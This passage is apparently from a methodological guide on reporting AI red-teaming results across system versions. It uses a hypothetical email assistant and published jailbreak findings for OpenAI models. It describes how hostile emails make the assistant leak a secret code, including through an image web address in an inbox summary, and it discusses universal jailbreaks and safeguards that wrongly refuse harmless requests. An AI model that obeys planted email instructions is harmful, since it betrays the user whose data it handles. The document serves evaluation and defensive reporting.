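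Two accounts can differ without any cheating, because developers release new versions to some users before others and settings may vary by country. *CertClaim* (2026) finds that existing checks on whether a coding service runs the model it claims to run can wrongly flag honest providers after authorised changes to their deployment. Evaluators who find an unexplained difference should ask for the deployment records.

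Technical proof that the tested system is the one in use would settle many such disputes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses running both the evaluated and the deployed system inside protected hardware, which could confirm that they use the same model and filters. The extra computation would limit this to a few critical systems, and many systems change more often than anyone audits them.

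### Tests that the defenders don't know about

European banks instead keep the test secret from their own security staff. Under TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, hired attackers imitate the groups most likely to target a particular bank and attack its live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test. DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms, has applied since January 2025. Under it, the authorities select which firms must undergo threat-led tests of this kind, generally at least every three years.

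Bank staff who don't know about a test can't harden the bank for it. If they notice an intruder and lock the account, their response is evidence of how well the bank defends itself. In a declared test, the evaluator would have to work out whether staff locked the account as normal practice or in response to the tester. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together so that the bank can learn from it.

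The pharmacy could copy much of this arrangement. One director and the named contact would know about the test, but the people who adjust the filters and review flagged accounts would not. The director could still order stricter settings, so the evaluators would also need the deployment records. Secrecy works for a test of the full safeguard stack in normal operation. It is impractical when evaluators need a helpful-only model or a disabled filter, because engineers have to set those up, and a small company may have only one who can.

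### Labelling the change, then removing or adopting it

Suppose the pharmacy openly lowers its threshold on 3 June because of a live attack. It labels the change "temporary hardening" in the log, gives the configuration a new identifier and sets an end date of 10 June. If the pharmacy can't set an end date, it should name an event that will end the change, such as the release of a fix, and a date on which to review the change.

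The evaluators then test with and without the hardening. They test the usual threshold of 0.90 on an isolated copy, because restoring it on the live site would expose customers to the attack. They record successful attacks and blocked honest messages for each version. If they have time to test only one version, they should choose the usual threshold, which the live site will use again after 10 June.

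To check that the hardening has ended, the evaluators resend 50 honest messages that the filter blocked only at the strict threshold. They send them from both a declared account and an unlinked one, and all 50 should get through from each. The share of honest messages blocked in ordinary traffic should also return to about 1 per cent. If a tool was disabled, the evaluators ask the assistant to use it. If reviewers were added, they compare the staff rota and reply times with the baseline.

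If the pharmacy prefers to keep the stronger protection, it has to accept the 9 per cent or reduce it, as Evolv's customer did by taking bags out of the scanner's path. For example, the pharmacy might settle on a threshold of 0.70 and train the filter on honest questions about doses. Neither of the earlier success rates would apply to this new configuration. The evaluators therefore measure both rates again, and the change is recorded in a new log entry as a lasting fix.

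If the live attack is still under way on 10 June, the pharmacy can extend the hardening with a new entry, a new reason and a new date. After two or three extensions, the strict threshold has become normal operation, and the report should describe it that way and state that it blocks 9 per cent of honest messages.

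## Fixes made during the test and how they are retested

When a developer fixes a flaw during the test, the evaluator should keep the original finding in the report, with its date, its result and the configuration attacked, and describe the fix next to it. Readers need to know what the fix repaired and, because the developer means it to last, will also want to know whether it works.

A fixed flaw still belongs in the report because people used the product before the repair, though developers may object that the finding makes a repaired product look bad. If hostile emails could hijack the mail assistant until 19 June, a customer may want to check what it sent from her account in May. The fix may also fail, or the developer may withdraw it, and whoever runs into the flaw again will need the original details. Fixed flaws are also evidence about flaws that nobody has found yet. If one team found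 a single flaw in three weeks and another found 14, the last of them on the final afternoon, the second product probably has more left to find, even if both reports list no open flaws.

### FedRAMP's report template

FedRAMP (2024) gives assessors of US government cloud services a report template that keeps fixed flaws on record. The assessor lists risks still open at the end of the assessment in a workbook, the Risk Exposure Table. Fixed risks go on a separate tab, "Risks Corrected During Testing", but only after the assessor has validated the fix. Fixes made after the final report go on another list. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization SAR Debrief Guidance* (2022), the provider describes what it did, points to the evidence, and keeps the assessor's identifier for the risk so that officials can trace it back.

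The template has separate dates for initial testing and for remediation testing, when the assessor checks the fixes. Readers can then see which results describe the service before the fixes. Another table lists every departure from the test plan, with an identifier, a description and a justification, or "N/A" if there were none. The configuration issue that kept AISI from checking the final GPT-5.5 safeguards would belong in this table.

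Remediation sometimes uncovers new risks. FedRAMP records these in the provider's list of open problems, the Plan of Action and Milestones, and leaves them out of the Risk Exposure Table because that table describes the service at one point in time. This works for FedRAMP because the officials who decide on the service see both documents. Readers of an AI evaluation usually get only the report, so evaluators should list new flaws there, under a separate heading and with the identifier of the configuration that has them.

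FedRAMP also distinguishes fixed risks from those only made less serious. Mitigating factors can lower a risk's rating from high to moderate, but the risk stays open. It also stays open while the provider waits for a supplier's patch, as the pharmacy would have to if the flaw were in its rented model. The template's tab for corrected risks is less suitable for AI reports because assessors also use it for false positives, meaning reported flaws that turned out not to exist. This is convenient for tracking, but anyone who counts the rows will overestimate the number of fixes.

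An entry for the mail assistant, adapted from this template, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original finding | F-03: hostile emails make the assistant send out the secret code |
| Result before the fix | 24 of 100 emails succeeded on C0, in initial testing (2 to 18 June) |
| Fix | Since 19 June the assistant can't write to an address that it found only in an email (C3) |
| Result after the fix | 12 of the same 100 emails succeeded on C3, in remediation testing (22 to 26 June) |
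| Status | Open |

The finding stays open because the fix stopped only half of the successful attacks. FedRAMP has an equally strict rule that the assessor marks a whole security control as failed if part of it fails.

### Four levels of evidence for a fix

Suppose the developer improves the fix, creating configuration C4, and tells the evaluators that the flaw is gone. How much a reader should trust this claim depends on whether and how anyone has checked it.

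| Level | What somebody has done | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The developer reports that it fixed the flaw | Whether the fix works at all |
| Replayed | The developer or an evaluator ran the known attack on the changed system, and it failed | Whether a variation would succeed |
| Retested | Independent evaluators searched for new attacks on the changed system and adapted to the fix | Whether customers have this version |
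| Live | An evaluator confirmed the fix in the system that customers use | How long it will stay there |

When the 100 old emails are replayed on C4, all of them fail, and a report that stopped there would give the success rate as zero. Evaluators who know how the fix works then write 20 new emails, and 3 succeed. The new emails tell the assistant to put a picture in its summary of the inbox. The picture's web address contains the secret code, so the code reaches the evaluators' server when the user opens the summary. The developer had blocked one way of sending out the code, but the assistant still obeyed instructions in emails.

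Evaluators need time and information to retest a fix well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that outside testers could read a safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers labelled their messages. This let them look for weak points far more systematically than with ordinary access. Including someone who had no part in the original attack also helps, because people tend to try variations on what worked for them before.

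Confirming a fix in the live system shows that customers have it, but not how well it resists new attacks. For example, an evaluator who resends one old attack email to the live mail assistant learns only whether the fix has arrived. The report should therefore state both the test and where it was run, as in "replayed on the live system, 30 June".

### How much a clean retest shows

Suppose that all 20 attack attempts in a retest fail. If they are fresh, independent draws from the attacks of concern, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate *p* is about 14 per cent, found by setting (1 − *p*)²⁰ to 5 per cent, as for clean results on a frozen system. If one of the 20 succeeds, the bound rises to about 22 per cent. Evaluators need 59 attempts, all failing, to lower the bound to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

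Twenty failed replays of the attack the fix was built for give no such bound, because they are not a random sample of the attacks of concern. Suppose the known attack makes up a tenth of what real attackers would try. The replays put an upper bound of about 14 per cent on that attack's success rate, but every other attack might still succeed. The overall rate could be as high as 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 100%, or about 91 per cent.

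Red-teamers' attempts are not really independent, so the hours they need to find a working attack often describe a system better than the number of attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses this kind of measure and reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

The hours testers needed to find an attack also help in planning the retest. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop their universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. If testers have a constant chance per hour of finding such an attack, and find one every six hours on average, the chance that they find nothing in *t* hours is e^(−t/6). Even if the fix did nothing, a one-hour retest would find nothing about 85 per cent of the time, so a clean hour is very weak evidence that the fix works. It takes 18 clean hours to bring that chance down to 5 per cent.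 Eighteen hours is best treated as a minimum, because the six-hour average is based on a single result and real searches often need hours of preparation before anything works.

### GPT-5.5: two statements about the same launch

AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many turns. OpenAI then made updates, but AISI couldn't verify that they stopped the jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* repeats AISI's account. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI also reports that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns.

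Both statements can be true because they concern different attacks. OpenAI describes the external campaigns separately from AISI's work, and its claim about blocked jailbreaks covers only those from the campaigns. Suppose the campaigns produced 12 verified jailbreaks and AISI found one more. The launch configuration could have blocked the 12 but not AISI's, or it could have blocked all 13 without AISI being able to confirm it.

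The evidence for the campaigns' jailbreaks reaches the "replayed" level. The replay has the advantage of using the launch configuration, but it leaves out jailbreaks that OpenAI rated less severe or hadn't verified. For AISI's jailbreak, the evidence is only "stated". OpenAI says it made updates but doesn't say that they stopped the attack.

Neither statement shows whether AISI's jailbreak still worked on launch day or how long a skilled team would have needed to find another. Testers might have answered the first question in an afternoon by rerunning the jailbreak from an ordinary account after the release.

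### ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that, under certain conditions, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest of its one-day fix. Ordinary software flaws often have a definite repair, so the fix may well have been sound, but checking it would have taken more than one replay of the attack. The attack worked about half of the time, so a single replay would fail about half of the time even without a fix. Five replays in a row would all fail without a fix only about 3 per cent of the time.

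The system card for the same product, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, covers biological misuse. AISI tested OpenAI's o3 model and an earlier set of safeguards over four rounds of attack and patching. Each new round gave AISI a chance to get around the earlier patches. AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven, and when it published the card, it still planned to send AISI the updated system for further testing.

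OpenAI also hired 16 red-teamers with relevant doctorates, who made 179 submissions. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded its internal risk thresholds. OpenAI patched some of these and decided on review that the others were allowed content, but it doesn't say how many it patched. FedRAMP's tab for corrected risks also obscures the number of fixes when assessors add false positives to it.

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0 per cent of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI added mitigations. These before-and-after figures are a good example of how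 to report a replay. OpenAI also makes clear that the zero applies only to this attack.

Four private red-teaming firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it "mitigated" all their findings before launch. This could mean that OpenAI removed each flaw or only made it harder to exploit. FedRAMP would require OpenAI to record which it did.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. As of launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. That forecast is more useful than a list of blocked attacks because it suggests the fixes had not removed the underlying weakness.

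OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports replays of known jailbreaks separately from new rounds of automated attack. In the replays, OpenAI found no material regressions, and neither the older cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. The replays alone would have made Astra's safeguards look better than they were, because searches for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and is continuing to test them.

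Improved refusals are a different kind of evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain, but at the new rate an attacker with ten independent tries would still have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless another safeguard stopped the attack.

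| Fixed flaw | Level of evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: AISI's universal jailbreak | Stated | Whether it worked at launch |
| GPT-5.5: other campaigns' jailbreaks | Replayed on the launch configuration | How hard new ones are to find |
| ChatGPT Agent: CAISI's attack | Stated | Whether the fix withstands variations |
| ChatGPT Agent: AISI's seven attacks | Stated, with a retest planned | The result of that retest |
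| GPT-5.6: best automated jailbreak | Replayed by OpenAI | The success rate of variations |
| GPT-5.6: AISI's jailbreaks | Retested in successive rounds, with new jailbreaks each time | How the launch version would do in another round |
| GPT-6 Astra: known jailbreaks | Replayed, then retested by OpenAI's own attackers | How well the newest mitigations hold |

### New flaws and extra refusals

A fix can introduce a new flaw. For example, the mail assistant's developer might let the assistant consult and update the user's address book to decide which addresses are safe. A hostile email could tell the assistant to save a stranger as a contact and then write to that stranger. Evaluators who replayed only the attacks that had worked before might miss this flaw.

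Evaluators should also rerun attacks that failed before the fix, because the fix may make some of them succeed. The mail assistant's total fell from 24 successes to 12, but those 12 might be 10 emails that also succeeded before the fix and 2 that had failed. Because replies vary at random, the evaluators then run each of those 2 emails ten times with the fix and ten times without it. If one succeeds 7 times out of 10 with the fix and never without it, the fix has probably opened a new route of attack.

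A fix can also stop the system from doing legitimate work. Users often ask the assistant to send an invoice to an address that a client gave in an email, which the new rule forbids. Suppose the assistant completed 194 of 200 ordinary tasks before the fix and 176 after it. The evaluators should report the 18 lost tasks next to the drop in successful attacks, and look at what those tasks have in common. If 15 of the 18 involve a client's address, the developer could have the assistant ask the user to approve those messages instead of blocking them.

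Red-teamers can report wrongful refusals as they find them. For ChatGPT Agent, these made up 25 of the 179 submissions. OpenAI also tested its biological monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous content, but about 35 per cent of what it flagged was harmless or low-risk. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses to catch more of the dangerous ones.

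Evaluators have to measure refusals in the layer that changed. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided refusing 98.9 per cent of harmless biology requests, compared with 91.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. That test covers the model's trained refusals and excludes the monitors. In the cyber domain, OpenAI says that the GPT-5.6 safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and can get in the way of harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Testing the model alone would miss the harmless requests that these safeguards block.

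### Continuous fixing or a final test

Evaluators and developers can fix flaws during testing, or they can stop making changes and test one final version. OpenAI favours ongoing collaboration, which it argues can go deeper and yield more than one-off evaluations before a release. Its 2025 work with AISI on biological safeguards is the best support for this view, since AISI's reports during testing led to fixes throughout the product. Fixing flaws during testing also gets each improvement to users sooner and lets testers move on to subtler flaws once the obvious ones are gone.

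The drawback is that nobody measures the final version. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that product's safeguards, points out that red-teamers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, so it is now unclear how hard it is to find more. GPT-5.6 is a clearer case. AISI broke its cyber safeguards in every round before launch, and OpenAI then patched what AISI had found. The launch version may have been much stronger than earlier versions, but AISI had not yet completed a round without finding a universal jailbreak.

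A record of how long each round took would partly address this criticism. If testers with the same access needed 2, 5 and then 14 hours in successive rounds, the safeguards are probably improving. The comparison may understate the gain, because testers get faster with experience. But the times give little information about a patch added after the last round.

A final test concentrates effort on one version. If evaluators have 120 expert hours and spread them evenly over eight versions, each version gets 15 hours. If they instead spend 80 hours while the developer is making fixes, they have 40 left for the final version. Assuming, as earlier, a constant chance of finding an attack per hour, evaluators who search for *t* hours and find none can be 95 per cent confident that finding one takes at least *t*/3 hours on average. That lower bound is about 5 hours after a 15-hour search and about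 13 hours after a 40-hour search.

The 40 hours leave testers less time to help the developer improve the product, and they may delay the release. This is usually worthwhile for a major release. For a small weekly update, replays and a short retest of the changed part are more realistic. If the product is live, testers need a frozen copy so that users don't have to wait for urgent fixes.

If the final test turns up a flaw, the developer should still fix it before release. The evaluator then reports the result for the version tested and lists the later fix separately, with the level of evidence that it works. Restarting the final test after every fix could delay a release indefinitely, so the developer and evaluator should agree beforehand which findings require a new final test. A universal jailbreak should require one, but a single wrongly answered question could wait for the next round.

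## Writing claims that match the configuration tested

By the end of a test, the change log may contain results for four or five versions of a system, including some that no customer ever used. Most readers won't open the log and will see only one or two sentences in a summary or a news story, so the evaluator needs to name the tested version in those sentences.

### A sentence pattern

The evaluator can use one pattern for every claim and fill it in from the log:

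> From [date] to [date], [evaluators, with their access and inside knowledge] spent [hours] attacking [system, configuration identifier], with [safeguards] on and [safeguards] turned off or added for the test. [Number] of [number] attempts succeeded ([rate]; 95 per cent interval [range]). An attempt counted as a success if [rule]. Ordinary users had this configuration [from … to … / at no time].

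The mail assistant's evaluators sent the same 100 hostile emails to each configuration. Their claim about normal operation, C0, might read:

> From 2 to 4 June, three evaluators attacked the mail assistant in configuration C0, with all its usual safeguards on. They knew the filter's categories but not its scores, and had spent 60 hours writing 100 hostile emails. The assistant sent the secret code to their server in 24 of 100 attempts (95 per cent interval 17 to 33 per cent). Customers had this configuration until 19 June.

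The claims about C2 and C3 can be shorter, because the evaluators and emails were the same:

> From 9 to 18 June, the emails succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts (3 per cent; 1 to 8) against C2, in which the user had to approve every message to a new address. The developer added this rule only to the test accounts, and customers never had it.

> From 22 to 26 June, the emails succeeded 12 times in 100 (12 per cent; 7 to 20) against C3, which can't write to an address it found only in an email. Customers have had C3 since 19 June.

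These are Wilson intervals. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 per cent, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. For C2 it gives a range of −0.3 to 6.3 per cent, which includes impossible negative success rates. Wilson's formula gives 1.0 to 8.5 per cent. Neither formula accounts for an attacker who is better than the evaluators, so the pattern includes the evaluators' hours and knowledge.

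Published claims often include only some of the relevant details. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that AISI's universal jailbreak took six hours of expert work, but gives no dates, number of requests or identifier for the version attacked. For the jailbreaks from its other campaigns, OpenAI names the "final launch configuration" but doesn't say how many jailbreaks there were.

### What the three results support

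The 3 per cent figure is no evidence about normal operation, though a sales team would probably want to quote it. Customers never had the approval rule, and without it the same emails succeeded 24 times. Even if the developer later gave every customer the rule, it couldn't simply reuse the figure, because the evaluators acted as the user and turned down every request that looked wrong. A busy customer with ten approval requests a day may accept them all.

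Pooling results from different configurations creates a different error. An evaluator who knows that the filter was off in C1 might leave those attempts out and combine the rest, which gives 39 successes in 300 attempts, or 13 per cent. No configuration tested had that rate. The interval for the pooled figure is 10 to 17 per cent, narrower than those for C0 and C3 because there are three times as many attempts. But the pooled figure is less useful, because its interval contains neither the 24 per cent measured on C0 nor the 3 per cent measured on C2.

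The C3 result supports a present-tense claim only while customers have C3 and nobody has changed it. If the developer replaces C3 with C4 on 29 June, the evaluator has to write from then on that customers *had* C3 from 19 to 29 June. If the developer had installed C3 only on a test server, the present tense would have been wrong from the start. Before publishing, the evaluator should check that the live settings file still has the hash logged for C3, and run a live trial to confirm that the assistant is using those settings. Because the emails are older than the fix, the claim should also call the 12 per cent a replay result.

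### The rule for testing laboratories

Laboratories that test physical products already have to limit their claims in this way. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires reports to include a statement that "the results relate only to the items tested, calibrated or sampled" (reproduced in Tomase, 2024, *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Section 7.8 “Reporting of Results”*).

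Accreditation bodies, which check whether laboratories follow the standard, take this statement seriously. European Accreditation's *42.1 Question on Reporting* considers a laboratory that left it out because the report already gave the product's serial number. The answer is that every test report needs the statement, so that nobody extends the results to other items. Similarly, an evaluator who writes "C2" beside the 3 per cent also has to state that the result doesn't apply to C0 or C3.

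Customers often press laboratories to apply a result to products they didn't test. A2LA, an American accreditation body, described in April 2026 how manufacturers ask laboratories to add new model numbers to old reports, sometimes years after the test. The manufacturers may argue that the products differ only in their labels, regional versions or firmware. A2LA says a laboratory accredited for testing can't decide whether its results apply to a product it didn't test. The manufacturer has to make and justify that claim, or a certification body can assess it. The laboratory may list model numbers that the customer supplies, but only in a labelled annex, apart from the results.

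The mail assistant's developer might similarly want to apply the C3 result to its phone app because the app uses the same model. The evaluator can attribute that claim to the developer and include the developer's reasons, but it shouldn't appear among the findings.

Several other rules in the standard are useful for AI reports:

- The laboratory marks information that the customer supplied and adds a disclaimer if it could affect the results. If the customer chose the sample, the results apply to the sample "as received". An evaluator who couldn't inspect the settings can write "C3, as supplied by the developer".
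- The report lists additions to the test method, deviations from it and exclusions.
- Calibration certificates give the results before and after any repair, if both are available. (This rule doesn't cover ordinary test reports, but an evaluator can follow it by reporting C0 next to C3.)
- A laboratory that declares a product to have met a limit has to state its decision rule, meaning how it took uncertainty into account.

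The verdict can depend on the decision rule. Suppose the developer promised a large customer that fewer than 15 per cent of such emails would succeed. C3 passes if only the measured 12 per cent counts, but fails if the whole interval must be below the limit, because the interval reaches 20 per cent. The parties should choose the rule before they see the result.

NIST (2018) also recommends a note that nobody may reproduce only part of the report without the laboratory's written approval. The note gives the evaluator grounds to object if a developer puts the 3 per cent figure in an advertisement, though it won't stop a journalist from quoting a single figure.

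### STREAM's questions about versions and safeguards

Reporting standards for AI are newer and more detailed about the system tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing for each. Four of them directly concern changes in configuration.

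One criterion covers the versions tested. To earn half a point, the report must state which versions the evaluators used, whether any was identical to the deployed model, and whether each had the full set of deployment safeguards or a reduced one. If none was identical, a full point also requires an estimate of how the tested versions' capabilities differ from those of the deployed model. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that no established method exists for this. They accept a comparison on a benchmark that neither version has mastered, an account of important differences in training, or a brief description in words.

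A small difference between versions can matter if the result is close to a threshold. In OpenAI's test of laboratory know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus of 80 per cent once OpenAI excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with more computation, scored 81.67 per cent. A claim that "GPT-5.5" is below the expert level on this test is therefore true only of the version with less computation. Evaluators also cannot assume that a version without safeguards will score higher. McCaslin and colleagues point to an earlier OpenAI model that did better on two evaluations with its mitigations than without them, perhaps because the training that made the version without mitigations more compliant also made it less competent.

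A second criterion covers the mitigations (STREAM's term for safeguards) that were active in each evaluation. The report must name them and state whether the evaluators tried to get around them. For a full point, it must also describe how hard they tried, for instance in hours, or explain why they didn't try. If refusals affected the results, the report should say how much, for example by counting the refused questions. The standard's invented example of a good answer mentions 240 hours of work by an internal red team, which lets a reader judge how serious the attempt was.

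The other two criteria concern the results. One is to report an uncertainty range with its confidence level, along with the number of test runs. The other is to report results under important alternative conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, or to state that none were tested. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a table with one row per condition.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card answers some of these questions well. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints, versions of the model saved during development, with the biological filters off. The card gives the dates and discloses that the checkpoints "differ slightly" from the deployed model and that SecureBio planned to test the deployed model too. But readers can't tell from "slightly" whether the deployed model is more or less capable. CAISI's cyber specialists used launch versions of the model and switched to one with reduced refusals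 when they met a refusal. The card discloses this, but without a log of which model gave which answer, nobody can apply the finding to the launch model alone.

SecureBio labels results more precisely in its own report on a pre-release assessment. It names the version ("Pre-Release Checkpoint 2") and the reasoning setting, and it corrects other models' scores for refusals before comparing them.

STREAM's first version covers only benchmark evaluations, which use a fixed set of questions. McCaslin and colleagues expect they could easily extend it to cybersecurity, but they warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. The four criteria above apply to security reports almost unchanged. Because red-teamers learn as they go, a security report must also describe their knowledge and hours, even if no safeguard was in their way. It also needs the change log, because none of the 28 criteria covers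 whether the system changed between the first attempt and the last. STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so the report of a poor test can still get a full score.

### How much detail reports contain

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, which is some evidence that the standard is practical, since each developer could presumably have added details that a competitor had published. The comparison can't show whether developers follow STREAM, because all three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed. These reports were among the most detailed of the time, and others were probably worse.

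*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, combines information about models, benchmarks and test runs into one record per result. Its framework covers mitigations, adaptations and differences between runs, and an evaluator could record there that a test used a pre-release version. The online tool built on the framework includes only items likely to appear in published documents. It leaves protections added mid-run to linked records, such as a preregistered plan. A voluntary field shows whether a model is maintained, deprecated or superseded, but not whether evaluators tested the released version.

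Reuel and colleagues ran the tool on about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, developers supplied none of these settings and outside parties supplied 16.6 per cent. For the median benchmark, the documentation covered 10.7 per cent of the fields in the framework's working version.

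These figures cover benchmark results of all kinds, so they aren't a compliance rate for security tests. Some settings may also be reported in documents the tool didn't collect. Still, researchers who accept results without a reported temperature are unlikely to record filter thresholds carefully.

Missing settings matter because reported results often differ. Most model-benchmark pairs (98.2 per cent) had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold about half the time. Readers can't tell whether such a gap comes from the model or the test setup unless both reports describe the setup.

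### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on one benchmark

A well-documented example comes from outside security. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

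The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The two settings in its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) are the ones the adapter uses, retained reasoning and compression.

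ARC Prize named the harness beside each score, but the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 99.9 per cent without naming the harness. Several news stories then compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published the comparison too. Astra leads Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses makes the lead look like 92 points.

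Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Standard harness is the fair choice for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter may be closer to what a customer gets from software that uses the same two settings. The choice of harness also affects tests of hacking ability, where the consequences are more serious because a weak harness could make a dangerous model look harmless.

### A one-page report table

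The evaluators can fit the mail assistant's results on one page. Above the table, they state what is the same in every row: the three evaluators, their 60 hours of preparation, their knowledge of the filter's categories, and the rule that an attempt succeeds if the secret code reaches their server. The figures for C4 come from replays of the old emails and a retest with new ones.

| Configuration | Tested | Difference from C0 | Successful attacks (95% interval) | Ordinary tasks completed | Who had it |
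|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 2–4 June | None | 24 of 100 (17–33%) | 194 of 200 | Customers, until 19 June |
| C1 | 5–9 June | Incoming-mail filter off | 61 of 100 (51–70%) | Not measured | Two test accounts |
| C2 | 9–18 June | User approves messages to new addresses | 3 of 100 (1–8%) | Not measured | Test accounts |
| C3 | 22–26 June | No writing to addresses found only in an email | 12 of 100 (7–20%) | 176 of 200 | Customers, 19–29 June |
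| C4 | 29–30 June | Improved version of the C3 fix | Old emails: 0 of 100 (0–4%); new emails: 3 of 20 (5–36%) | Not measured | Customers, from 29 June |

The table has no total row because a total would make readers more likely to pool the results. It shows "Not measured" so that readers can see that nobody checked whether the approval rule stopped people from doing their work.

Even with the table available, somebody will summarise it badly. These four claims all use real numbers from it:

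| Faulty claim | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Evaluators hijacked the assistant in 61 per cent of attempts." | It leaves out that the filter was off | With the filter off for two test accounts, 61 of 100 emails succeeded. With the filter on, as customers had it, 24 did. |
| "The fix cut successful attacks from 61 to 12 per cent." | It credits the fix with the effect of the filter | With the filter on both times, the fix cut successes from 24 to 12 among the same 100 emails. |
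| "The flaw is gone, because all 100 attacks now fail." | It treats a replay as a retest | All 100 old emails failed on C4, but 3 of 20 new emails written to get around the fix succeeded. |
| "One in four hostile emails sent to customers hijacks the assistant." | It treats the evaluators' emails as a sample of what criminals send | On C0, 24 of the evaluators' 100 emails succeeded in a test mailbox. The test didn't measure how often real attacks succeed. |

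### From offline tests to live use

The last of these errors is the hardest to avoid, because C0 was the configuration that customers had. But the evaluators tested it offline, in an invented mailbox with emails they had written. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 system card that, except where noted, the results in its system cards come from offline evaluations.

The choice of test material can greatly change a measured failure rate. In a set of deliberately difficult conversations about harassment, GPT-5.5 avoided disallowed output 82.2 per cent of the time, a failure rate of 17.8 per cent. OpenAI also estimated that the model would break the harassment policy in about 0.056 per cent of turns in conversations representative of ordinary traffic. The failure rate on the difficult set is more than 300 times that estimate. The difficult set consists of cases that earlier models handled badly, while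 most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment. OpenAI states that error rates on the difficult set don't represent average traffic.

Even the lower figure measures the model alone, not the live product. OpenAI expects fewer violations in production because other safeguards also apply there.

Suppose the mail assistant's customers receive 2 million emails a day and 1 in 10,000 is an attempted hijack. At the rate measured on C0, 48 of the 200 daily attempts would succeed. If most real attackers are clumsier than the evaluators and succeed 2 per cent of the time, only 4 would succeed. Both answers depend on guesses about how many attacks there are and how good they are, which the test can't check.

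An evaluator needs data from live use to make a claim about live use. The developer could search its logs for messages the assistant sent to addresses found only in an incoming email, then check a sample to estimate how many were hijacks. Without such data, the evaluator should report only the test result, writing "24 of our 100 emails succeeded" rather than "24 per cent of attacks succeed".

### When a claim should lapse

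A claim about a past test stays true, but the same claim in the present tense eventually goes out of date. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 system card one day after publishing it to add information about API safeguards. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said it would keep running automated red-teaming during deployment, and would reproduce, mitigate and retest jailbreaks as people reported them. This is good practice, but it means the launch-day description of the safeguards will soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its system cards, includes later addenda to the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna cards.

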